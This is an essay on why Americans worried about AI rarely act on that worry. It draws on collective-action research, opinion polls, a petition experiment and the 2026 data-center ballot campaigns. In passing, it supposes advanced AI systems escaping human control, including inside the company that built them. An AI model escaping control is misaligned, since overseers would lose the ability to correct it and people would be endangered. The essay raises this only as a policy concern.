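A pollster would find almost the same level of concern in both offices, but a manager who judged by signatures would conclude that office B was content. The employees in office B could know exactly how worried their colleagues are and still be waiting for a second signature, so this isn't pluralistic ignorance.

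The failure in office B is fragile, however, because if one of the employees with a threshold of 2 signs on a whim, the other follows, and then everyone else does. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of such randomness makes the outcome depend less on who is in the group. One missing person therefore can't explain why tens of millions of worried Americans have done little for years, since somebody would have acted on a whim by now. The explanation would require a wide gap in thresholds, with many people willing to join a march of ten thousand but hardly any willing to join a march of fifty.

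### Why people protest despite the odds

Olson's calculation predicts too little action, since people do vote and march although one person almost never changes the result. It leaves out the benefit to others. If the law is worth $50,000 to each of about 330 million Americans, and the paralegal cares about each stranger one hundred-thousandth as much as she cares about herself, that benefit adds about $165 to the value of going to the meeting, so she should go. But then nearly every worried person should go, and they don't, so the corrected calculation predicts too much action.

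Psychologists have looked for the answer in how people feel about the groups they belong to. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* argues that a shared identity lets people with little individual power perceive, feel and act as a group. They then think about whether the group can win, and the small size of their own contribution matters less. *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)* likewise holds that protest requires people to believe in their group's power, rather than their own.

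*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) combined results from 182 independent samples to test three motives for collective action. *Injustice* is the sense that one's group is treated unfairly. *Efficacy* is the sense that the group can do something about it. *Identity* is attachment to the group, or to a movement that acts for it. The studies measured support for protest, intentions to take part, or actual participation, such as signing a petition.

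The table below gives the correlation of each motive with collective action, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An *incidental* disadvantage comes from a particular event or decision, such as a plan to build a wind farm nearby, while a *structural* one, such as discrimination against women, is part of how society works.

| Motive | All samples | Incidental disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
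|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

These are medium-sized correlations. A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in efficacy account for about 12% of the differences in collective action. The correlations for the three motives were weaker, between 0.21 and 0.30, when researchers measured actual behavior.

Anger mattered more than an unemotional judgment that something was unfair (0.49 against 0.34). Identifying with a movement mattered more than identifying with the disadvantaged group (0.43 against 0.34). In the 27 samples that measured all three motives, identity was linked to action both directly and through the other two, because people who identified with the group felt more injustice and more efficacy. The direct path was 0.21, and the indirect paths (0.26 × 0.28 through injustice and 0.19 × 0.28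 through efficacy) bring the total to about 0.34.

A new data center is an incidental disadvantage, while dependence on a few companies' decisions about AI looks more structural. People's belief that they can make a difference should therefore be a weaker predictor of who campaigns on AI in general than of who fights a data center. This seems to count against the powerlessness view, but the correlation would also be weak if almost everyone felt powerless, because protesters and non-protesters would then hold much the same belief.

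### Which motive is weakest for AI

Many Americans feel a sense of injustice because they think companies are taking risks with other people's jobs and lives. But most of the harm they fear hasn't happened yet, which makes it harder to be angry about.

Identity is probably the weakest motive for acting on existential risk. The threatened group is humanity, which includes the executives building the systems and the people eager to use them. No union, church or neighborhood represents humanity as a whole. Political parties often supply a ready-made identity, but most voters don't associate AI safety with either American party. Since identity is also associated with the other two motives, its absence would be an especially large obstacle to action.

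The answer may differ for jobs. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 all day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Truck drivers already share a trade, so if they don't organize against automation, a more likely reason is that they doubt they could stop it.

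People also act for moral reasons that don't depend on belonging to a wronged group. Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) added morality as a fourth motive in a larger analysis of 123,707 people. Someone who thinks it is wrong to gamble with human lives may protest without expecting to win.

An experiment could compare these motives directly. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes a design in which people talk with a chatbot and can then sign a real petition. The chatbot's strategies include arousing outrage at an injustice, telling people that they are the kind who act on their values, and explaining how individual actions produce results. Using the same design with a petition about AI safety would show which appeal gets the most signatures, though signing takes much less commitment than organizing.

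### Distrust of companies, government and parties

A worried person who wants to influence AI has to go through the companies, the government or a political party, and Americans have little trust in any of them. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and only 3% had a lot.

Confidence in government is also low. *Pew Research Center's Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February survey in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats but fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Between the two surveys, the White House passed from a Democrat to a Republican, which suggests that many people doubt the current administration more than they doubt government in general. Democrats who lack confidence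 for that reason can still act by trying to elect someone else.

But many people don't see an alternative to vote for. Labow reports that in AP-NORC's September poll, 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. The 39% may see no point in changing their vote, however frightened they are.

Distrust can also drive people to protest. Someone who trusted AI companies to police themselves would have no reason to campaign for a law. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government would let the companies "do whatever they want". She sounds more frustrated than resigned, and anger is one of the better predictors of collective action.

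So the effect of distrust depends on whom people distrust. Distrust of companies gives people a grievance, which should encourage them to act as long as they think someone can make the companies behave. Distrust of government takes away that hope. Many Americans distrust both, and we can't tell from the percentages which distrust affects their behavior more.

Evidence from other countries is thinner. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analyzed a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023, when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether respondents thought the planned rules were appropriate, too strict or not strict enough. Respondents could at least judge a specific proposed law, but their opinions of it don't show whether they felt able to influence it.

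### Whether anyone can stop AI

Many people expect advanced AI to arrive whether or not they want it. *Bryson Gillette's Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults about "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman" AI, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all mental work. Three quarters thought expert-level AI would be developed, and 15% thought something would prevent it. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67% and 23%. Some of those who expected prevention thought the technology would fall short, so even fewer expected the government to stop it.

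Just under two thirds of the same respondents supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe. The two majorities must overlap, so at least about 40% of adults both wanted a pause and expected expert-level AI to be built.

Expecting superhuman AI may leave these people feeling powerless, but it doesn't have to. Someone who thinks it will be built eventually can still want it to arrive in 2045, after researchers have learned to control it, instead of in 2028. The survey also found that adults who knew more about what AI could already do were more likely to expect advanced AI and to support strong regulation. Expecting the technology evidently doesn't stop people from wanting to control it, though wanting control falls far short of campaigning for it.

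A more direct question would be whether AI development would slow down if most Americans demanded it. Someone who answered no would lack collective efficacy, regardless of when she expected transformative AI.

Politicians and executives have encouraged the idea that nobody can stop AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, testified that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of the pause that some experts wanted, "I don't think it's going to happen."

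Blumenthal was predicting the behavior of a legislature in which he had a vote. If enough senators think a pause won't happen, they won't spend time on a bill for one, and they will turn out to be right. Voters who believe AI is unstoppable can make that belief come true in the same way, so the lack of a pause so far is weak evidence that one was impossible.

Leach also finds a contradiction in the testimony of industry representatives, who presented AI as unstoppable but warned that strict rules could stall it. Both claims could be true if strict American rules would only push development overseas, but that would mean one country can't slow AI alone, not that nobody can.

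Some heads of AI companies have since made the claim of inevitability harder to defend. By the autumn of 2026, they were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, according to Ortutay and Sanders. They would have to slow down themselves, and they evidently think it could be done.

### Whether a rival country would build it anyway

President Trump has resisted a slowdown on the grounds that China would gain an advantage. The strength of this argument depends on what one fears. If the main danger is a rival's military lead, racing looks better whatever China does, because the United States gets ahead if China slows down and avoids falling behind if China races. China can reason the same way, so both race, even if both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

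If the main danger is loss of control, building the most advanced AI first doesn't protect a country, because an American system that escaped control could kill Americans as easily as a Chinese one could. A government that believed this would gladly slow down if it could be sure the other country was slowing down too. Checking may be very difficult, but the two countries' interests would no longer be opposed. Few countries can build the most advanced AI, so their situation is closer to that of Hume's two neighbors, who can agree to drain a shared meadow, than to that of a thousand people trying to agree on the same project.

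Many Americans seem lukewarm about the AI race. *Pew Research Center's What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey in which 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and 22% thought it not too important or not at all important. In the same survey, 36% thought China was ahead, 12% thought the United States was, and a third weren't sure. In AP-NORC's September poll, slightly under half said competing with China should be a high priority for the government, far fewer than said the same of keeping AI under human control. *Axios' Americans to business* (2025) reports an earlier poll in which most people in every generation supported slower AI development, from 63% of millennials to 91% of baby boomers.

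These polls measure what people want rather than what they think is possible, so they don't directly test the powerlessness view. Someone may not care about beating China and still think it useless for their own country to stop. But the polls do make it less likely that Americans are inactive because they would rather win the race.

### Helplessness as an excuse

Believing that one is powerless is also convenient. People who say that nothing they do would matter can keep their time and money without thinking less of themselves. They may sincerely believe this and still have accepted it more readily than they would have accepted a reason to act. For Norgaard, however, helplessness was one of the unpleasant feelings that people avoided by not talking about climate change.

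People's sense of efficacy seems to affect whether they take collective action, which suggests that feeling powerless is not only an excuse. Van Zomeren and colleagues compared ordinary surveys with studies that allowed conclusions about cause, because researchers had either changed people's sense of efficacy or measured it before the action. The average correlation between efficacy and collective action was 0.36 in both groups of studies. People may still exaggerate how powerless they are.

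A new and easy way to influence AI, such as a local ballot measure, would help to distinguish people who sincerely feel powerless from people who want an excuse. We would expect the first group to use it and the second to find another excuse. Researchers could also ask people to judge the same action when someone else takes it. If a man says that his own letter to Congress would be useless but thinks his neighbor should send one, he probably has some reason for staying quiet other than the odds of success.

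## The view that there is little failure to explain

Avoidance, distance, fading attention and powerlessness are all explanations of why people who worry about AI fail to act on the worry. But suppose a man tells a pollster that AI could threaten human survival and then votes based on the price of gasoline. His vote is a failure only if he really expects AI to become that powerful, AI ought to matter more than gasoline, and the danger is well enough established to act on. Someone can reject any one of these claims and accept the other two, so there are three separate arguments that the gap between fear and action needs little explaining.

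### Opinions that form when the pollster calls

The first argument is that acceptance of transformative AI is shallow. On this view, many people have no opinion about AI until someone asks, and an opinion formed in a few seconds doesn't affect what they do next week. If both claims are true, their inaction doesn't conflict with their beliefs, because they had no settled belief about AI.

The political scientist Philip Converse made the classic case for the first assumption in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He studied surveys that had put the same questions to the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive surveys, when 10 in 20 would have done so by flipping coins. Suppose a share s of respondents hold firm opinions and always repeat them, while the rest answer at random and so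 repeat themselves half the time. Then

s + (1 − s)/2 = 13/20,

which makes s equal to 0.3. On this simple model, 30% of respondents had an opinion, and the other 70% had what Converse called *non-attitudes*.

Converse tested whether the people who switched sides had changed their minds. If they had, their 1956 answers should have matched their 1958 answers better than their 1960 answers, because by 1960 they had had twice as long to reconsider. On whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the 1956 answers matched both later sets about equally well, which is what would happen if most of the switchers were guessing.

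Later researchers thought this too harsh. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that vague questions caused much of the switching, since someone with a steady opinion can read a vague question differently each time. John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), proposed that people hold many, often conflicting, considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind first. On this view, their answers aren't random, but they don't express a single true opinion either. A nurse may think that AI is good at reading X-rays and that her son cheats with it, and remember a scientist on television saying it could kill everyone. She will probably sound hopeful if the previous question was about hospitals and worried if it was about weapons.

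Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that survey results about AI depend heavily on how the question is framed. Some questions give respondents little room to express doubt. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that 64% of American adults agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose, and 36% agreed with the opposite statement. The two shares add up to 100%, so the result doesn't show how many people had never thought about the issue.

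People sound less sure when they answer in their own words. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. When asked for a number, 66% predicted that AI would reduce employment. When asked to describe how automation and AI were affecting jobs, 37% wrote something pessimistic, 23% something balanced and 11% something optimistic. The other 30% said they didn't know or gave answers that fit none of these categories. The researchers also had an AI model rate how certain each answer sounded. About 20% of all respondents were both pessimistic and highly certain, which may be a better estimate than 66% of how many people have firm fears about AI and jobs.

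Respondents also knew little about the technology. Only 12% came close when estimating the number of industrial robots per 1,000 workers in their country. Only 24% picked the correct description of how chatbots work (they predict patterns) from three options, even though a right answer could earn them half a dollar or half a euro. That is below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that many people had a wrong idea rather than none. This fits Zaller's account better than Converse's.

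### What Americans expect AI to do

If the fear for human survival rested on a considered forecast, we would expect frightened people to think that AI will soon be very capable. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of American adults and 91% of responding Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Junghwan Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the full report, describes the samples as 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and 1,334 employees. The percentages exclude adults who chose "don't know", who made up 12–21% of the adult sample depending on the question. Counting them would lower the 39% to between 31% and 34%.

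In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of adults were concerned about human survival. If both samples describe the same public, and 39% expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, then at least 34% of adults are concerned but don't expect this (73 − 39 = 34). These two views are compatible, because Quinnipiac's question had no deadline and a terrorist could do great harm with an AI that could never make such a discovery. Still, the people who hold both views may not have thought them through.

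Americans also differ from experts about whether AI will do good. In the table below, the first two rows come from Sacher and colleagues' survey, and the last four come from the *AI Index Report 2026* by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

| Expectation | US public | Anthropic staff or AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% (staff) |
| AI able to do at least 80% of one's own current work by 2030 | 5% (workers) | Over half (staff) |
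| Positive about AI's effect on jobs | 23% | 73% (experts) |
| Positive about its effect on the economy | 21% | 69% (experts) |
| Positive about its effect on medical care | 44% | 84% (experts) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 64% | 39% (experts) |

Americans tend to expect less progress from AI than insiders do, and worse results. Their answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz 2026) reports an October poll of more than 7,300 adults, who expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. Someone can expect faster growth and still think that people like them won't benefit, so this result need not conflict with the 21% who were positive about the economy.

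The surveys also contain evidence against the idea that acceptance is shallow. Thirty-nine percent is a large share to expect a Nobel-level discovery within four years. The researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, and Park reports that the median adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, about twice the usual American rate, while the median employee's implied 17.1%. Many adults have apparently accepted more change than they realize.

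Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment. The link was about equally strong among workers and staff. Random answers wouldn't produce such a link, though a gloomy mood might.

A repeat of the survey in September gave similar results, with the 39% rising to 44%. That is weaker evidence of real expectations than it seems, because a thousand people flipping coins would also give nearly the same total every month. To find out how many Americans have real expectations about AI, researchers would have to ask the same people twice, as Converse's surveys did.

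### An experiment with speeches and petitions

Battiston and colleagues also tested whether political messages could change people's views on AI and get them to act. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable results. They randomly assigned respondents to read no speech or one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic speech, the politician predicted fewer jobs and lower wages, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced speech, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do some of both. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue.

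Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, gave their reasons, and chose the policies they liked. They could also say they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the three speeches. A link to the real petition appeared on the last screen.

Of those who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table gives the change each speech caused, in percentage points.

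| Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses as a concern | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (not distinguishable from zero) |

The pessimistic speech made people want more government action, but the study found no clear increase in their willingness to sign anything, though a true increase of up to about three points is still possible. The other two speeches made people less willing to sign, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, fits only two of the three speeches. The drop was about five points in the United States and too small to be reliable in Germany or Italy taken separately.

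Views on particular policies moved only a little. All three speeches, even the optimistic one, raised support for constraints on big technology companies, redistribution and education. The paper's discussion section says that the speeches didn't increase demand for redistribution or for regulating big tech, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Support for innovation tax credits rose by 3 to 4 points after the optimistic and balanced speeches. Readers of the pessimistic speech were more willing to tax robots than readers of the optimistic one.

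Almost 43% of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 320 people, or 3%, did. That is about one in fifteen of those who had said yes, although signing required them to finish the questionnaire and go to another website. The balanced petition got 52% of the signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the table shows only effects on intentions.

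About two months later, 2,991 of the respondents took a second survey, and the speeches no longer had a detectable effect on their policy views. This survey could easily have missed an effect of two or three points, but would probably have detected one as large as the original 6.7. About half of these people said they had become or would become politically active on AI, but they mostly meant talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

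These results partly support the argument that acceptance is shallow. Reading three paragraphs changed people's answers, but the change wore off and hardly anyone signed the petition. Zaller's account explains why it wore off, since a speech can briefly bring some considerations to mind without changing which ones a person has. But people who said AI policy mattered and didn't sign may have been sincere and not thought a petition worth the trouble. Persuading people at one step evidently doesn't carry them to the next, since Menon and Zhang's forecasts raised concern without changing policy views, and the pessimistic speech here changed policy views without a clear effect on willingness to sign.

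### Putting prices and the war first

The second argument is that people are worried about AI but are right to put other things first. High prices and the war with Iran are doing harm now, and Congress can do something about both. AI safety is also a technical matter, and few people think voters need to study the safety rules for aircraft.

Whether the ranking is reasonable depends on how much people think politics can change. Suppose high prices cost a father $3,000 a year, and he thinks the right Congress could halve that, saving him $1,500 a year. He also thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill him in the next 20 years. American regulators value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the risk costs him $200,000 (0.02 × $10 million), or $10,000 a year, more than three times what he loses to high prices. But if he thinks Congress could reduce the risk by only a tenth, the right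 AI policy is worth $1,000 a year to him, and prices should come first. If he thinks Congress could reduce it by a fifth, the policy is worth $2,000 a year, and AI should come first.

This calculation leaves out his two children, who face the same danger from AI but don't each add $3,000 to the family's losses from high prices. Counting them would triple the value of AI policy and rank it first even on the more pessimistic estimate. So the argument works well for people who think the risk is tiny or who doubt that Congress can reduce it. But people who doubt Congress are inactive because they feel powerless, so the argument shows only that their inaction makes sense given that belief.

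The argument also works better for votes, which force a choice between issues, than for other actions. Someone can sign a petition about AI in two minutes and still care about gasoline. Ranking AI fourth justifies giving it less time than the first three issues, but not necessarily giving it none.

Leaving AI to officials and experts is sensible if the people in charge are competent and trustworthy. A passenger can ignore the details of aircraft safety because a regulator can ground the plane. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 15% who trusted AI companies. But at present the companies make most of those decisions. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which used a 2024 survey of the public,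 reports that both the public and AI experts worried that regulation would fall short.

Battiston and colleagues found that AI and automation hardly featured in what were then the main parties' latest election programs in the United States, Germany and Italy, or in their leaders' Facebook posts. They suggest that parties had little to gain from the subject, since none of the three speeches made people more polarized and two made them less willing to sign. If so, voters may have been waiting for politicians to raise AI while politicians waited for evidence that it would win votes.

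### Why climate change may be a misleading comparison

The third argument is that the danger itself is in dispute. Saying that a person is in implicatory denial assumes that the danger is real and that she knows it. Norgaard could assume this about global warming. Mark Lynas and colleagues reported in 2021 that more than 99% of the peer-reviewed literature agreed that people were causing climate change. Anyone who explains inaction on AI in the same way assumes that the danger from AI is just as well established, which skeptics dispute.

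AI researchers disagree much more. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the date for the same chance that machines could fully automate every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should have been close together, and experts, too, apparently make up some of their answers on the spot. Many of them would probably give earlier dates now, because AI has improved greatly since 2023. Experts also disagree about more ordinary effects, such as those on employment. Stanford HAI reports that 39% expected fewer jobs and 19% expected more.

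Disagreement of this kind is not a reason to feel safe. If five engineers put the chance that a bridge will collapse at 1% and another five put it at 10%, nobody should drive across. A public that always waits for experts to agree will also sometimes act too late. Scientists disagreed more about climate change in the 1980s, when it would have been easier to prevent.

The argument also justifies inaction better than it explains it. Most Americans already say they are worried about AI, so their worry doesn't depend on a consensus. And the residents of Bygdaby did nothing about climate change even though the experts agreed, so expert agreement on AI might not change much either. The climate studies can still show how people live with a danger they accept, such as by keeping it out of conversation, but they can't show that AI is dangerous or that someone who doubts the danger is avoiding the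 truth.

### AI as normal technology

The best-developed alternative to the idea that AI is an emergency comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They mean this as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. Electricity and the internet were normal technologies in their sense, although both transformed society. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

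People who hold this view argue mainly that AI will change society over decades, however fast the technology improves. Before a new method brings most of its benefits, companies have to turn it into products, people have to adopt them, and workplaces and laws have to change. Electric generators were common for nearly 40 years before they raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

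Safety concerns slow adoption further. The essay describes a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which was no help in finding patients whom doctors had missed. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to move slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also think exam results exaggerate what AI can do in practice, since the bar exam mostly tests recall, while practicing law requires judgment.

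They conclude from this that governments should try to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse. They think drastic measures to stop superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They present their prediction as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it.

They now put more stress on how much has to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will limit how fast it changes society. They place themselves between two camps. One believes that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, a view they attribute to many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and tries to protect them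 from AI. In medicine, for example, the first camp expects AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but want to know how to make them faster.

They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and are testing for it. Their first results, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers written by leading AI agents, suggest to them that the gap is widening between AI's performance on open-ended work and on tasks with checkable answers.

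One objection is that AI is spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay suggested. The essay cited a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Rainie and Anderson found that by May 2026, 65% of adults had used a chatbot or similar system in the past week. But weekly use doesn't show how many hours of work AI does or whether offices have reorganized around it, so Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the economy.

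A more basic objection is that loss of control might not depend on adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risks come mostly from deploying AI rather than developing it. If they are right, slow adoption gives society time to notice problems and fix them. But if an AI system could escape control inside the company that built it, slow adoption by customers such as hospitals wouldn't prevent that.

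If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a voter who ignores calls to halt AI isn't ignoring an emergency. But Kapoor and colleagues say that adapting to AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and they call resilience the most neglected defense. A voter who agreed with them would still have reason to ask a candidate how the county's hospitals would cope with an AI-assisted cyberattack.

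## Where the explanations disagree, tested on the data center campaigns

In 2026, many Americans did act on an AI-related issue by campaigning and voting against data centers near their homes. Those campaigns can test the five explanations, which make different predictions about who will act, over what, and when.

| Explanation | Who acts | Over what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socially organized denial | People whose friends and neighbors discuss the danger openly | Troubles that people can raise without embarrassment | After someone breaks the silence |
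| Psychological distance | People who live or work near the harm | Harms that are local, visible and likely | When the harm arrives or is about to |
| Fading attention | Whoever is alarmed at the moment | The latest shock | Within weeks or months of it |
| Powerlessness | People with some influence over the decision | Decisions that are still open | When a vote or hearing is coming up |
| Little failure to explain | People with something definite to lose | Costs they can see and weigh | When acting is worth the trouble |

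The explanations disagree about whether people hold firm beliefs about AI. Four of them assume that most people who say they fear advanced AI mean it. If many of these people instead have no settled fear, their inaction needs little explanation, and a town that rejects a data center over its water supply should show no special interest in AI development afterward.

The distance and powerlessness explanations also differ on whether nearness is enough to make people act. On the distance view, a woman who has ignored forecasts about AI for years should start to act when a company proposes a data center half a mile from her house. On the powerlessness view, she would get angry but not act unless she and her neighbors could influence a decision about it, such as a rezoning vote.

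Finally, the explanations differ on whether neighbors have to talk before they act. If shared norms keep a subject out of conversation, somebody has to break those norms before anyone can organize, and people with high thresholds also have to see others act before they join. On the other views, a resident with a grievance can vote on it without having discussed it with anyone.

### The votes of 3 November

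CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states that would restrict data center construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026) and won only in Harwood, North Dakota. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports 13 states but describes the same lopsided result.

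These towns aren't a random sample, because residents are most likely to force a vote where a project has already angered people. But opposition is also common nationwide. In March, 71% of adults told Gallup they opposed an AI data center in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Quinnipiac's polls, opposition to an AI data center in the respondent's community rose from 65% in March (Quorum Report, 2026, *Poll finds 65 percent of Americans oppose construction of data centers*) to 72% in the fall (EconoTimes).

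The wording of the question also matters here. The Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026) describes a July poll in which only 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Donald Trump's opposed a data center within three miles of their home.

Despite the opposition, few voters treated the issue as a top priority. Only 30% rated it extremely important in Gallup's October poll, and a survey in five battleground states found that it was not a major priority, according to NewsRadio 600 WMT's *Survey* (2026).

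An issue can rank low and still win 40 votes out of 41, because a ballot measure removes the competition between issues that keeps AI near the bottom of the rankings. A man who chooses his member of Congress by the price of gasoline can also vote against a data center on the same ballot, and it takes him only a few more seconds. The results are therefore good evidence of what people want, but not of how much they care.

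### Ten towns in Ohio

The people who put the measures on the ballot had to do far more than vote. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan grassroots movement, supported campaigns to amend the charters, or basic laws, of ten Ohio cities and villages to restrict very large data centers. Ruddock reports that all ten succeeded. Jessica Baker, a co-founder of the movement, said more than 70% voted in favor in places including Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton.

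Some of the Ohio measures targeted a project that a developer had already proposed. Others were preemptive, in places where voters had only seen what happened to neighboring communities in Ohio and the wider Midwest.

Charters were useful to the campaigns because a small group of residents can put an amendment on the ballot. The Ohio constitution requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the last municipal election. In a town where 2,000 people voted, that is 200 signatures, so a volunteer who collects 20 has gathered a tenth of the total needed.

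Olson's calculation comes out differently for the volunteer than for the paralegal who wanted a national AI law. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) asked people who did not support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate would win them over, and the median answer was $10,000. If stopping the data center is worth that much to the volunteer, and an evening of collecting signatures costs her $60 for a babysitter, she should go as long as she raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The paralegal could raise the chance of passing the law by only one ten-thousandth of a point. People have reason to overstate their price in a survey, but even at $1,000 the volunteer would need to add only six points, which is believable for one of the first people to join.

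In Plymouth Township, Pennsylvania, residents booed and shouted at a public hearing in August, according to WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026). At a meeting in New Jersey shown in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, a woman told officials to end the project, resign or face legal action. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes ordinary residents around the country who risked arrest.

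Many of these campaigns could also build on earlier work. Mahoney (2026) notes in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that Black environmental organizers had been fighting the same battle for years.

State politicians responded. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order in July that paused state environmental permits for up to a year. In November, Georgia and Maine elected governors who had called for a pause or moratorium on construction. A network of pro-AI political groups, funded by donors including OpenAI's president, spent millions on the midterms but, in Ruddock's judgment, achieved little. Ruddock acknowledges that voters also had prices, corruption and immigration enforcement on their minds, so it would be a mistake to credit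 data centers with the governors' victories.

### What opponents object to

Most of the objections people give are about the building and what it consumes. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents said electricity costs were part of their reason, 64% said water use and 41% said noise. But the pollster offered only those three reasons, so nobody could give dislike of AI as a reason.

The order of these reasons also depends on who is asking. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports Harvard polling in which many Americans cared less about their power bills than about how a data center would affect community life. According to RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted*, half of the people in a Gallup poll who were concerned about local construction mentioned the drain on resources, and 18% specifically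 mentioned water. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026), which covers the November votes, adds local control, land use and the speed of the expansion.

Candidates tied data centers to issues voters were already angry about. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate race, connected them to the cost of living. In Texas, organizer Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same politicians closing their schools and "giving billions to data centers".

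Clean power seems to change many people's minds about data centers. Climate Power's *POLLING MEMO* (2026) reports that voters supported data centers powered by clean energy by a margin of 25 points in an early February survey of 5,428 people. Climate Power campaigns for clean energy, and opposition has grown since then, so the margin today is probably smaller. But it would be hard to explain why clean power changes so many minds if most opponents wanted to keep AI from being developed at all.

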